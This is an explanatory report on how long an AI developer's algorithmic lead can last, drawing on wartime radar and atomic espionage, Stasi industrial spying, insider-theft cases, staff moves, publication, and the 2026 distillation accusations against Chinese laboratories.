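In the Second World War, Britain and Germany each kept the same radar countermeasure secret, although the other already knew of it. An aircraft would drop thousands of strips of metal foil, each about half as long as the radar's wavelength, to fill the enemy's screens with false echoes. Both countries had tested the strips, called Window in Britain and Düppel in Germany, by early 1943. Both held them back for fear that the enemy would copy the trick and use it against their own radar.

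Britain had Window ready in the spring of 1942 but first used it in July 1943, over Hamburg. German radar operators could no longer pick out the bombers, and Britain lost only 12 of 791 aircraft that night, a much lower share than usual. British crews had flown without this protection for more than a year because Britain wanted to keep the technique from Germany, which already knew about it. Secrecy also hurt Germany, because the Luftwaffe's leaders had restricted work on Düppel so tightly that their radar crews had no defence ready.

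The British were also waiting for better radar and a weaker German bomber force to make Britain less vulnerable. That reason for delay would have held even if British commanders had known about Düppel. A leader that holds something back to prepare its defences should base its plans on how long those defences will take, because the rival may already know the secret.

### How quickly AI developers repeated each other's work

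The waits in AI have been much shorter. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, showed that a much larger model trained on more text could do many tasks without special training for each. Ben Cottier, an AI researcher who studied how such models spread, estimated that others would have taken six months to do the same if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor its earlier paper on how performance improves with scale. He gave a 90% chance that the true figure was between one and 18 months.

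Cottier started from the trend in training compute, which suggested that GPT-3 had arrived about 11 months early. He then shortened the estimate because the leading companies were already becoming more interested in language models. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, seems to have been working on forerunners of its large model Gopher before OpenAI announced GPT-3. But nobody announced a comparable model for a year, and a DeepMind researcher told Cottier that GPT-3 had given the laboratory a push. This mixed evidence justifies a wide range, from one month, which would hardly make secrecy worth the effort, to 18 months, which is more than twice the current American lead.

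Announcement dates can be misleading here. DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, but it had finished training Gopher a year earlier, only about seven months after OpenAI's announcement. Cottier guesses that OpenAI had also waited about seven months after training GPT-3 to announce it. By that estimate, DeepMind finished training its model about 14 months after OpenAI did.

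AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a scientific competition in November 2020. DeepMind at first described the method only in outline. Within seven months, a small academic team at the University of Washington nevertheless built a system that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts. DeepMind published its full method in July 2021, on the same day the team's paper appeared in a journal.

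The best-known Chinese example took even less time. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. It also said that o1 improved with more of this training and more time to think. It withheld the details of its method and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning.

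DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1, and the finished version, R1, four months after o1, on 20 January 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a well-known maths competition, about as many as o1. The central method was simple. DeepSeek gave its model problems with answers that a computer could check and rewarded it for correct answers. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

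By September, DeepSeek already had the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, which it had published in February 2024 in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It may also have had help from OpenAI's products, since OpenAI accused it of training on their answers. But Epoch AI notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months, so DeepSeek's circumstances alone don't explain how quickly rivals caught up.

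The four months start when OpenAI showed o1 to the public. Journalists had been reporting on a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023. If OpenAI already had the essential method by then, DeepSeek finished its model about 14 months later, and ten of those months had passed before o1's release. Outsiders can't tell how far the project had got in 2023, so 14 months is an upper guess.

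### Why the news alone speeds up the search

Epoch AI compares the rush after such a breakthrough to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. Researchers who hear of a success also learn where to look. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas for making its models reason, only one of which works, and each takes two months to test. Testing them one at a time in random order would take 11 months on average. If an announcement rules out all but three of the ideas, the average drops to four months, so the laboratory saves seven months without learning any technical details.

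The effect on budgets may be even larger. A manager who doubts that any of the ten ideas will work may not pay for a single test. Building GPT-3 required somebody willing to spend millions of dollars on a larger model, rather than a great new algorithm. After May 2020, other companies knew that the money would not be wasted. Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up similar work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with the same range of one to 18 months.

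A leader that sells its product reveals what the product can do, even if it hides the method. OpenAI deliberately made the GPT-3 paper dull and published it without the usual blog post. For the first six weeks, Google searches for the model stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Then people with early access began to show on Twitter that it could write working software, and interest rose sharply. A company that wants to delay a rival's search for the method has to keep quiet about what the model can do, which usually means keeping it off the market.

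News of the leader's work also helps a rival only so much. Epoch AI notes that even a company that knew exactly how to copy a new model would need perhaps three months for the training run, while the leader moved on. A company that didn't know how would also have to run experiments to find out. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so what they learn from others clearly hasn't replaced their own research.

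### A checklist for shelf life

A leader can estimate how long a secret will last by finding a similar past case and adjusting for the differences. The comparison should begin with the number of capable teams working on the same problem anywhere in the world. The count must include friendly companies and universities, since any of them may publish.

The estimate also depends on how much of the method the rival can get from public papers, software and data. If only a small piece is missing, the secret will not last. Skilled teams need less of this public material than weaker ones do. Cottier guesses that access to GPT-3's training code would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to copy the model, about two months, but Meta only about two weeks.

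Having enough compute to find and test the idea can matter more to a rival than its researchers' talent. Epoch AI observes that companies with a lot of compute made many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models and the discovery of how performance grows with scale. Some techniques also bring larger gains in larger models, so a team that can run only small experiments may test the right idea and discard it.

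Finally, the leader should ask what outsiders can see, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call observability. They note that users easily notice that a model reasons before it answers, while a subtle training trick may not show in the model's behaviour. An insight may become visible only when the product comes out, and the leader should then re-estimate its shelf life.

The table applies these tests to reasoning models as of September 2024 and to a hypothetical training technique that brings no measurable gain until a model is as large as the leader's newest one.

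| | Reasoning models, September 2024 | Technique that works only at the largest scale |
|---|---|---|
| Competing teams | Most leading AI companies in both countries | The few companies that can afford such a model |
| Shared public base | Papers on step-by-step reasoning and reinforcement learning | General training methods, but no sign that this one helps |
| Compute needed | Perhaps a tenth of the leader's | About as much as the leader's |
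| Visibility from outside | High: users see the model reason, and OpenAI named the general method | Low: users see only a better model |
| Estimated time to independent discovery | 3 to 9 months | 19 months or more |

The closest precedent for reasoning models was AlphaFold 2, where outsiders also knew the result and the outline of the method. It suggests that a rival would need about seven months. The number of competitors and the modest compute required should shorten that time, while uncertainty about the recipe should lengthen it. The actual time was four months, though the estimate is easier to make in hindsight.

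How soon the rival discovers the invented technique depends on its compute, because it can't find out that the technique works until it reaches the leader's present scale. At the growth rate used earlier, a rival with a ninth of the leader's compute needs about 19 months to get there. That estimate would fall sharply if the rival rented enough chips abroad for one very large experiment. It might also be too high because AI now speeds up research, which none of the earlier cases reflects.

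Even if the rival needs 19 months to find the technique alone, the technique may lose its value sooner. At the rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for progress up to 2023, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a fifth in 19 months, and one of those methods may replace the technique. An engineer who can explain it in a few sentences may also change employers long before then. The less likely a rival is to find an insight alone, the more the length of the insight's advantage depends on whether the leader can prevent leaks.

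## Finding where knowledge leaks through people, theft and publication

A leak shortens the lead only if it beats the rival's own research. The rival has to receive the secret and then put it to use, so a leak matters when:

months until the secret leaks + months to put it to use < months the rival would need alone

Suppose a rival would take twelve months to get a training method working in its own models without help, but only three months if someone brought it the method. If an engineer brings the method over after four months, the rival has it working after seven, and the leader loses five months of its lead. If the engineer arrives after ten months, the leader loses nothing, because the rival would finish sooner on its own. A leader can list the ways a secret might get out, roughly date each one, and set aside those that would come too late to matter.

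### How soon competitors find out

In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms to study how quickly rivals learned about a firm's new technology. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Within about a year, they knew in detail how a new product or process worked.

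At that speed, leaks would barely shorten a one-year lead, because a rival a year behind would be finishing its own version by the time it learned how the leader's product worked. Leaks of the decision to develop a product are more dangerous in industries with long projects. If a new aircraft takes six years to develop, a competitor who hears about it after 18 months can start work four and a half years before the leader finishes. AI companies release new models every few months, so at the speed Mansfield found, a model would be on sale before rivals heard of the decision to build it.

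Firms take longer to build on each other's work than to hear about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, by Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, uses citations to measure how quickly ideas spread between American companies. The most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 for technology. These figures overstate how long a rival needs, because a citation appears only after a firm has learned of the work, used it and published something of its own. Mansfield's figures understate it, because a firm may know how a competitor's product works and still be unable to copy it.

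The firms of the 1980s may also be a poor guide to how fast AI knowledge leaks, though it's hard to say whether it leaks faster or slower than theirs did. A competitor then could buy a new machine and take it apart, which nobody can do with a model that stays on its maker's servers. But an employee can now copy thousands of pages in an afternoon. Mansfield's averages cover ordinary commercial rivals, and a government that badly wants a particular secret may get it much sooner.

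### What the atomic spies gave away

The Soviet Union got secrets of the atomic bomb before the bomb existed. Its most important source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the United States with a British team. In 1944 he worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a method of separating the rare form of uranium that can fuel a bomb, and from August 1944 to June 1946 he was at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. He sent the Soviet Union detailed written figures on both, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Independent reports that detailed sketches began to reach Yuli Khariton, a leading Soviet bomb designer, shortly before the first American test in July 1945.

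Fuchs also spared the Soviet Union some expensive mistakes. The United States hadn't known which way of separating uranium would work best, so it built three plants, each using a different process. Gaseous diffusion turned out to be far better than the others, and it was the one Fuchs knew.

Other spies gave much less. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, handed over uranium samples and a general report on atomic energy. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, supplied sketches of the bomb and of the moulds for its explosives, but he lacked the training to answer a Soviet official's question about the mathematics. Greenglass and Fuchs shared a courier, who later offered to visit Greenglass again on a trip to see Fuchs. The courier's Soviet superior told him it wasn't worth the trouble.

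About 200,000 people took part in the project. The Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred could have betrayed information of sweeping importance, partly because most workers knew only what their own jobs required. A leader drawing up a list of leaks should therefore start with the people who understand the whole method.

### The forecasts of 1946 to 1949

American intelligence analysts didn't know about Fuchs, and they expected the Soviet bomb much later than it came. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces their forecasts, and Burr's (2009) edited collection of declassified documents on the Soviet test adds the last forecast.

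| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
| July 1948 | Most likely mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| 24 August 1949 | Unchanged |
| 20 September 1949 | Most likely mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. The final forecast came three weeks later, three days before President Truman announced the test.

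The analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore. In 1947 an informant at a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany reported that it was making 30 tons of purified calcium a month for shipment to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year, and calcium this pure had no use except in making uranium metal. The shipments implied that the Soviet Union could produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month, but the analysts trusted their pre-war geological surveys instead. According to Steury, they also based their timetable on the American project, which left out the help the Soviet Union got from spies, published information and captured German scientists, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

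### How much time the spies saved

Most estimates of the time saved are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave that range in 1950, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Joint Committee estimated that Fuchs and three others saved 18 months or more. Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, gives an estimate of a year or two, while Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view more cautiously as months or even years. William Laurence, a *New York Times* science writer who had visited Los Alamos during the war, thought the spies saved at least three years and perhaps ten, but he gave little reason for so high a figure.

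The Soviet test came 49 months after the American one. If espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, the gap would otherwise have been 61 to 73 months, so espionage shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third.

The same estimate shows how easy it is to blame too much on spies. The Soviet bomb arrived about 46 months before the estimated date of mid-1953. Espionage explains 12 to 24 of those months, and the rest came from misjudging what the Soviet Union could do by itself. An official who blamed spies for the whole error would have overestimated the effect of the leak by a factor of two to four.

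Khariton had sketches of the bomb in the summer of 1945, but the first Soviet test came four years later. The Soviets couldn't use the design until they had the material for a bomb, and their ore often contained only 1–2% uranium, compared with 50% or more in the best ore the United States controlled. An AI leader should likewise judge how much a leaked training method matters by what else the rival lacks.

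Nobody in 1951 had a correct list of the spies, either. The Joint Committee counted the physicist Bruno Pontecorvo among its four betrayers because he had fled to the Soviet Union in 1950, though it had no proof that he passed on anything before then. It missed Theodore Hall, a Los Alamos physicist. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare credits Hall and Fuchs with saving the Soviet Union a year or two. The committee also missed Oscar Seborer, who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. Historians identified him only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The known leaks are therefore a poor measure of the total, even decades later.

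### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

The atomic bomb was a single project with unusually valuable secrets. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) measured the effect of spying on a whole economy over two decades. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police and intelligence service, kept a database of the information its informants sent from the West between 1970 and 1989. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items, each with its date, source and keywords.

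In the working-paper version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explain how they used the keywords to assign each item to an industry. They then checked whether industries that received more stolen information later closed more of their productivity gap with West Germany, after allowing for each country's own research and how far behind each industry had started. They measured total factor productivity, which is the output that the amount of labour and capital can't explain.

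An industry that was about to catch up anyway might have attracted more spies, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. To guard against this, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the analysis using only informants active since the start of the period, and again using the sudden loss of certain informants. The estimated effect became somewhat larger. They also found that the stolen information had no effect on West Germany's productivity gap with other developed countries, as one would expect if it helped only East Germany.

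The published study concludes that East German productivity, as a share of West German productivity, would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. If an East German factory was 40% as productive as a West German one, it would have been only about 35% as productive without the spying. Relatively few high-quality pieces of stolen information produced most of the benefit, and industries closer to the West German frontier gained more.

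That last result is worrying for an AI leader because Chinese companies are close to the frontier. A company that already builds nearly the same models can probably use a stolen method at once, while one that is far behind may not know how to use it. But theft may add less to what Chinese companies know than it added to what East Germany knew, because East Germany had few lawful ways of learning from the West. Chinese companies can read American papers, hire people who have worked in American laboratories and use many American products. Glitz and Meyersson also found that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's ordinary research, so its spies supplied some knowledge it might otherwise have produced itself.

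### The routes out of an AI company

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a leader can protect algorithmic insights by locking away the most valuable ones and leaving the rest open, even if a few carry most of the value. They see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important ones are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

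For their RAND study, they consulted 20 experts in AI and security, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. They compiled 44 routes by which an insight could reach someone who shouldn't have it. Most came from an earlier RAND study of model weights, but six are specific to insights, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking. Four of RAND's nine categories concern break-ins to computers and accounts. With those four combined, the list looks like this:

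| Group | Routes | What the leader needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins to computers and accounts | 10 | Which systems hold the insight and who can log in |
| AI tools and models | 5 | What the company's own AI assistants can read, and whom they answer |
| People | 7 | Who knows the insight, including former staff |
| Surveillance, networks and other devices | 9 | Where staff discuss the insight or display it |
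| Physical access | 9 | Which offices, homes and devices hold a copy |
| Suppliers | 4 | Which outside firms and software have access |

The experts consistently put human sources first in importance, though only seven routes run directly through people. They worried especially about employees who unintentionally give something away in conversation or a conference talk. They rated the human routes as highly feasible for attackers at all five of RAND's levels, from an amateur with $1,000 and a few days to the most capable states. Several routes are open even to the amateur because they depend on mistakes inside the company.

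A newer worry is that an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code may show a restricted method to an employee who has no permission to see it. This can happen without an outside attack, and each additional person who learns the method can pass it on.

The 20 experts judged what an attacker could do, and their judgments can't show how often insights have reached China by each route. A leader can use these judgments to decide where to look first, but it would need its own records of departures, incidents and access to estimate how much knowledge is leaking.

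The number of people who know a secret matters as much as their loyalty. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. If 30 people know it, there is a 74% chance that it stays secret for the year. If 300 people know it, the chance is 5%. A secret that more staff need for their jobs is therefore harder to keep, even if the staff are equally loyal.

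### The Google engineer and the OpenAI intruder

Linwei Ding's case shows that an insider can take a large amount of material, though the amount may reveal little about the lead. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied confidential files to a personal account while in contact with Chinese technology companies. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), relaying Reuters, puts the total at about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. Other reports mention more than 2,000 confidential pages.

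An early-stage Chinese company had offered Ding the job of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. A company document said it only needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than twelve months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges.

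No public evidence shows that a Chinese company built better AI with Google's files. Ding's lawyers argued that there was no evidence of commercial use and that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury rejected the defence, but the theft convictions didn't depend on whether the files had helped anyone. Chhabria called the theft systematic and brazen at the sentencing, though in August he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The theft's effect on the lead is unknown, and it may have had none.

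Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, more than 21 months after he started copying files. That delay is about three times the present American lead of seven months. Prosecution may deter other employees, but it comes too late to keep a particular method from a rival this close behind.

A company may also choose not to disclose a break-in. *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed it, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. If that belief was right, the leak may not have reduced the American lead. But outsiders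 could not check it for more than a year, and a government that relies on reported incidents will miss others like this one.

### Staff who change employers

Employees can lawfully take much of what a company knows with them when they leave. Engineers who resign must leave their files behind, but they still remember what they learned, such as which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Such moves don't directly reduce the American lead, but they spread the same knowledge to more companies, each of which can then lose it to China.

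Some people move straight to the rival. Lu Qi, a senior Microsoft executive, joined the Chinese search company Baidu in 2017 to oversee its AI work and left a year later. He then ran a programme for young companies in China, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist.

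An employee who leaves for the rival brings knowledge of the leader's methods as of that day, which then goes out of date. A steady flow of departures is more serious because it keeps the rival's knowledge recent. If someone with up-to-date knowledge moves to the rival every six months, that knowledge is never more than six months old and is three months old on average. If the rival needs another three months to put each method to use, its methods would trail the leader's by about six months on average, however well the leader protected its computers. This estimate overstates the danger, because few people know all of a company's methods and most who leave don't go to China. But a company could count how often someone who knew a whole method left for a competitor.

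### Published papers

Publication is the only leak that the leader can time. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Chinese and American companies have built on it ever since. A company can use the formula for leaks to work out how long to wait before publishing. If a rival would get a method working on its own in twelve months, and would need three months to do it from a paper, publishing after nine months doesn't help the rival finish any sooner.

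Stopping publication can itself reveal a secret. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded, rightly, that the United States had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to start its own, according to The New York Review of Books, which draws on Holloway's history. The letter may not have changed anything, because Soviet spies had also obtained a British report that judged a bomb feasible. An AI company would reveal less by going silent, since everyone already knows that it is trying to build better models. But if a company had published freely on one technique and suddenly stopped, that could still be a clue.

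The leader can also learn from the rival's papers. DeepSeek has published detailed accounts of how it trained its models, which American companies can read. An agreement among American companies to publish nothing wouldn't in itself change that, but Chinese companies might respond by publishing nothing either.

### Telling a leak from independent discovery

When a rival releases something that resembles the leader's secret, people tend to look first at how quickly it appeared. Speed is a weak clue, because it depends on how long the rival would have needed alone, and the forecasts of the 1940s were wrong by years. A leader can work out how far any clue should shift its suspicion with a standard rule of probability:

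odds of a leak after the clue = odds before × (chance of the clue if there was a leak ÷ chance of the clue if there was none)

Arbitrary choices and errors that the rival shares with the leader are much better evidence of a leak than a shared good idea, which any competent team might reach. Suppose the leader first puts the chance of a leak at 25%, or odds of one to three. If the rival's version then appears after four months, which would happen in 80% of cases with a leak and 40% of cases without one, the odds double to two to three, a 40% chance. If instead the rival's software contains the same pointless mistake as the leader's, which would happen in 30% of cases with a leak but only 1% without one, the odds rise to ten to one, a 91% chance.

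American officials had clues of both kinds in the 1940s. In early 1947 Bernard Baruch, who had led the American delegation to the United Nations atomic energy talks, reportedly told Congress that Soviet delegates were using phrases and asking questions that could only have come from secret information. Fuchs's arrest three years later explained why. In October 1949 Senator Edwin Johnson asked how the Soviet Union could "stumble on to the very best way" of making a bomb without help. The Soviet Union did have help, but Johnson's argument was weaker than Baruch's, because good physicists who compare the options may well pick the best one on their own.

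The rival's earlier work can also suggest whether it developed a method itself. DeepSeek had published R1's learning algorithm before OpenAI released o1, which makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek did much of the work itself. A finished method with no failed attempts behind it would look more suspicious, but companies rarely publish their failures, so outsiders usually can't tell whether there were any.

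Usually only direct evidence settles whether knowledge leaked. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in 1945 with papers that exposed May, and Fuchs confessed after an American lead prompted Britain to investigate him. Without a confession or documents, the question can stay open indefinitely. Historians still disagree about the Soviet hydrogen bomb more than 70 years later. Even if OpenAI is right that DeepSeek trained on its models' answers, DeepSeek may also have found the main method independently.

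Nobody has counted how often knowledge leaks without the leader finding out, and the governments involved aren't neutral judges. In October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four others, saying that Ding's company had knowingly engaged in or benefited from theft. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Neither government said how many months, if any, the stolen files had saved.

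A rival can also use stolen knowledge and still do most of the work itself, as the Soviet Union did with its first bomb. The leak's effect is then best measured by how much sooner the product appeared, but even the best estimate may be a range as wide as the one to two years that Fuchs and his fellow spies are thought to have saved the Soviets. Even that estimate came too late to act on, because Britain arrested Fuchs in early 1950, some months after the Soviet test.

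## Judging what a rival gains by training on another company's model

A rival without a spy in the leader's company can still learn from its product through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the one being trained the student. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Google, for example, distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, according to Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

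### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. To distil one model, the teacher, into another, the student, a developer shows the student a question and the teacher's answer, then adjusts the student's weights so that it gives each token of that answer a higher probability. After thousands of examples, the student also answers new questions more like the teacher.

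Google researchers developed the original distillation method in 2015 for recognising images and speech. They trained a student model on a teacher model's probabilities as well as its final answers. If the teacher gives a photo a 90% chance of showing a husky, 9% a wolf and 1% a cat, the student learns that huskies look more like wolves than like cats. Customers of a commercial language model usually get only the finished text, so a student model trained on it learns less from each answer.

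The number of answers can still be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of compute because they pay for an expensive query once and can reuse the answer.

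OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a student model can also learn from the teacher's reasoning or from its judgments about which answers are better. The reasoning is especially valuable because it contains steps that the final answer leaves out.

### What carries over and what doesn't

DeepSeek tested distillation on its own reasoning model, R1. It trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compared the results on AIME, a hard school maths competition, MATH, an easier set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

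| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

(R1 is larger than the table suggests, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token.)

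Skill at the easier maths problems carried over very well, and even the smallest student model solved 84% of them. But it got only 34% of the four-option science questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. A likely reason is that a small model can learn a way of working through a problem but has less room for facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are plausibly distilled from its larger ones, also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

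Long tasks are also difficult for the student, because small differences in accuracy compound. On a task that requires 20 steps without an error, a teacher that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67% of its attempts. A student that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes only 36%. The teacher's transcripts may not help the student much, because they show how the teacher recovers from its own mistakes, and the student makes different ones.

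Reinforcement learning deals with this because the student model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes. Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task. A company that distils a competitor's model therefore still has to build practice tasks and pay for the compute to run them.

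The teacher model's safeguards may not carry over either. A student model can learn to find software flaws from the teacher's harmless coding answers, without also getting the training and filters that make the teacher refuse to help with an attack.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with models that had reached the same scores without distillation. On the science questions, the models without distillation had used several times as much compute for pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text. On MATH, they had used hundreds of times as much or more. The savings from distillation vary too much between benchmarks to judge the method by only one.

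The evidence on broad ability is thinner. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of direct comparisons. Savings in tokens and parameters don't convert directly into savings in compute, but Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold. It doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

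If training compute grows fourfold a year, the rate used earlier for the compute ratio, a twofold saving in compute would still be worth six months, a threefold saving ten months and a fourfold saving a year. Chinese models are about a year closer to the frontier than the compute ratio alone would predict, so a fourfold saving could in principle explain the whole difference.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, probably doesn't account for the whole year. Epoch AI's examples are mostly small models that learned from bigger ones, and a company trying to match the model it learns from may save less. Chinese companies also have capable engineers and methods of their own. A reasonable guess is that distillation accounts for three to six months of that year, though nobody has measured it directly.

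### The accusations and replies of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. The company said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and the details of Moonshot AI's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. All three companies wanted Claude's reasoning or its ability to write code and use tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

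In September, Anthropic accused at least seven Chinese laboratories and reported much larger numbers, which Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists:

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
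| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | not accused | over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |

The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

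An exchange can be a single line or a long programming session, so these totals are only a rough guide to what the companies gained. Lambert suggests about 10,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, ten million exchanges would have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion tokens, so the exchanges alleged in February explain little of DeepSeek's progress.

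The US government also took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

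On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. According to MeriTalk, it named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had taken billions of tokens since late 2024. CyberScoop reports that the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

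China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no basis in evidence or law. It called distillation a neutral method that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) gives a translation. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai did not immediately answer the Associated Press's request for comment.

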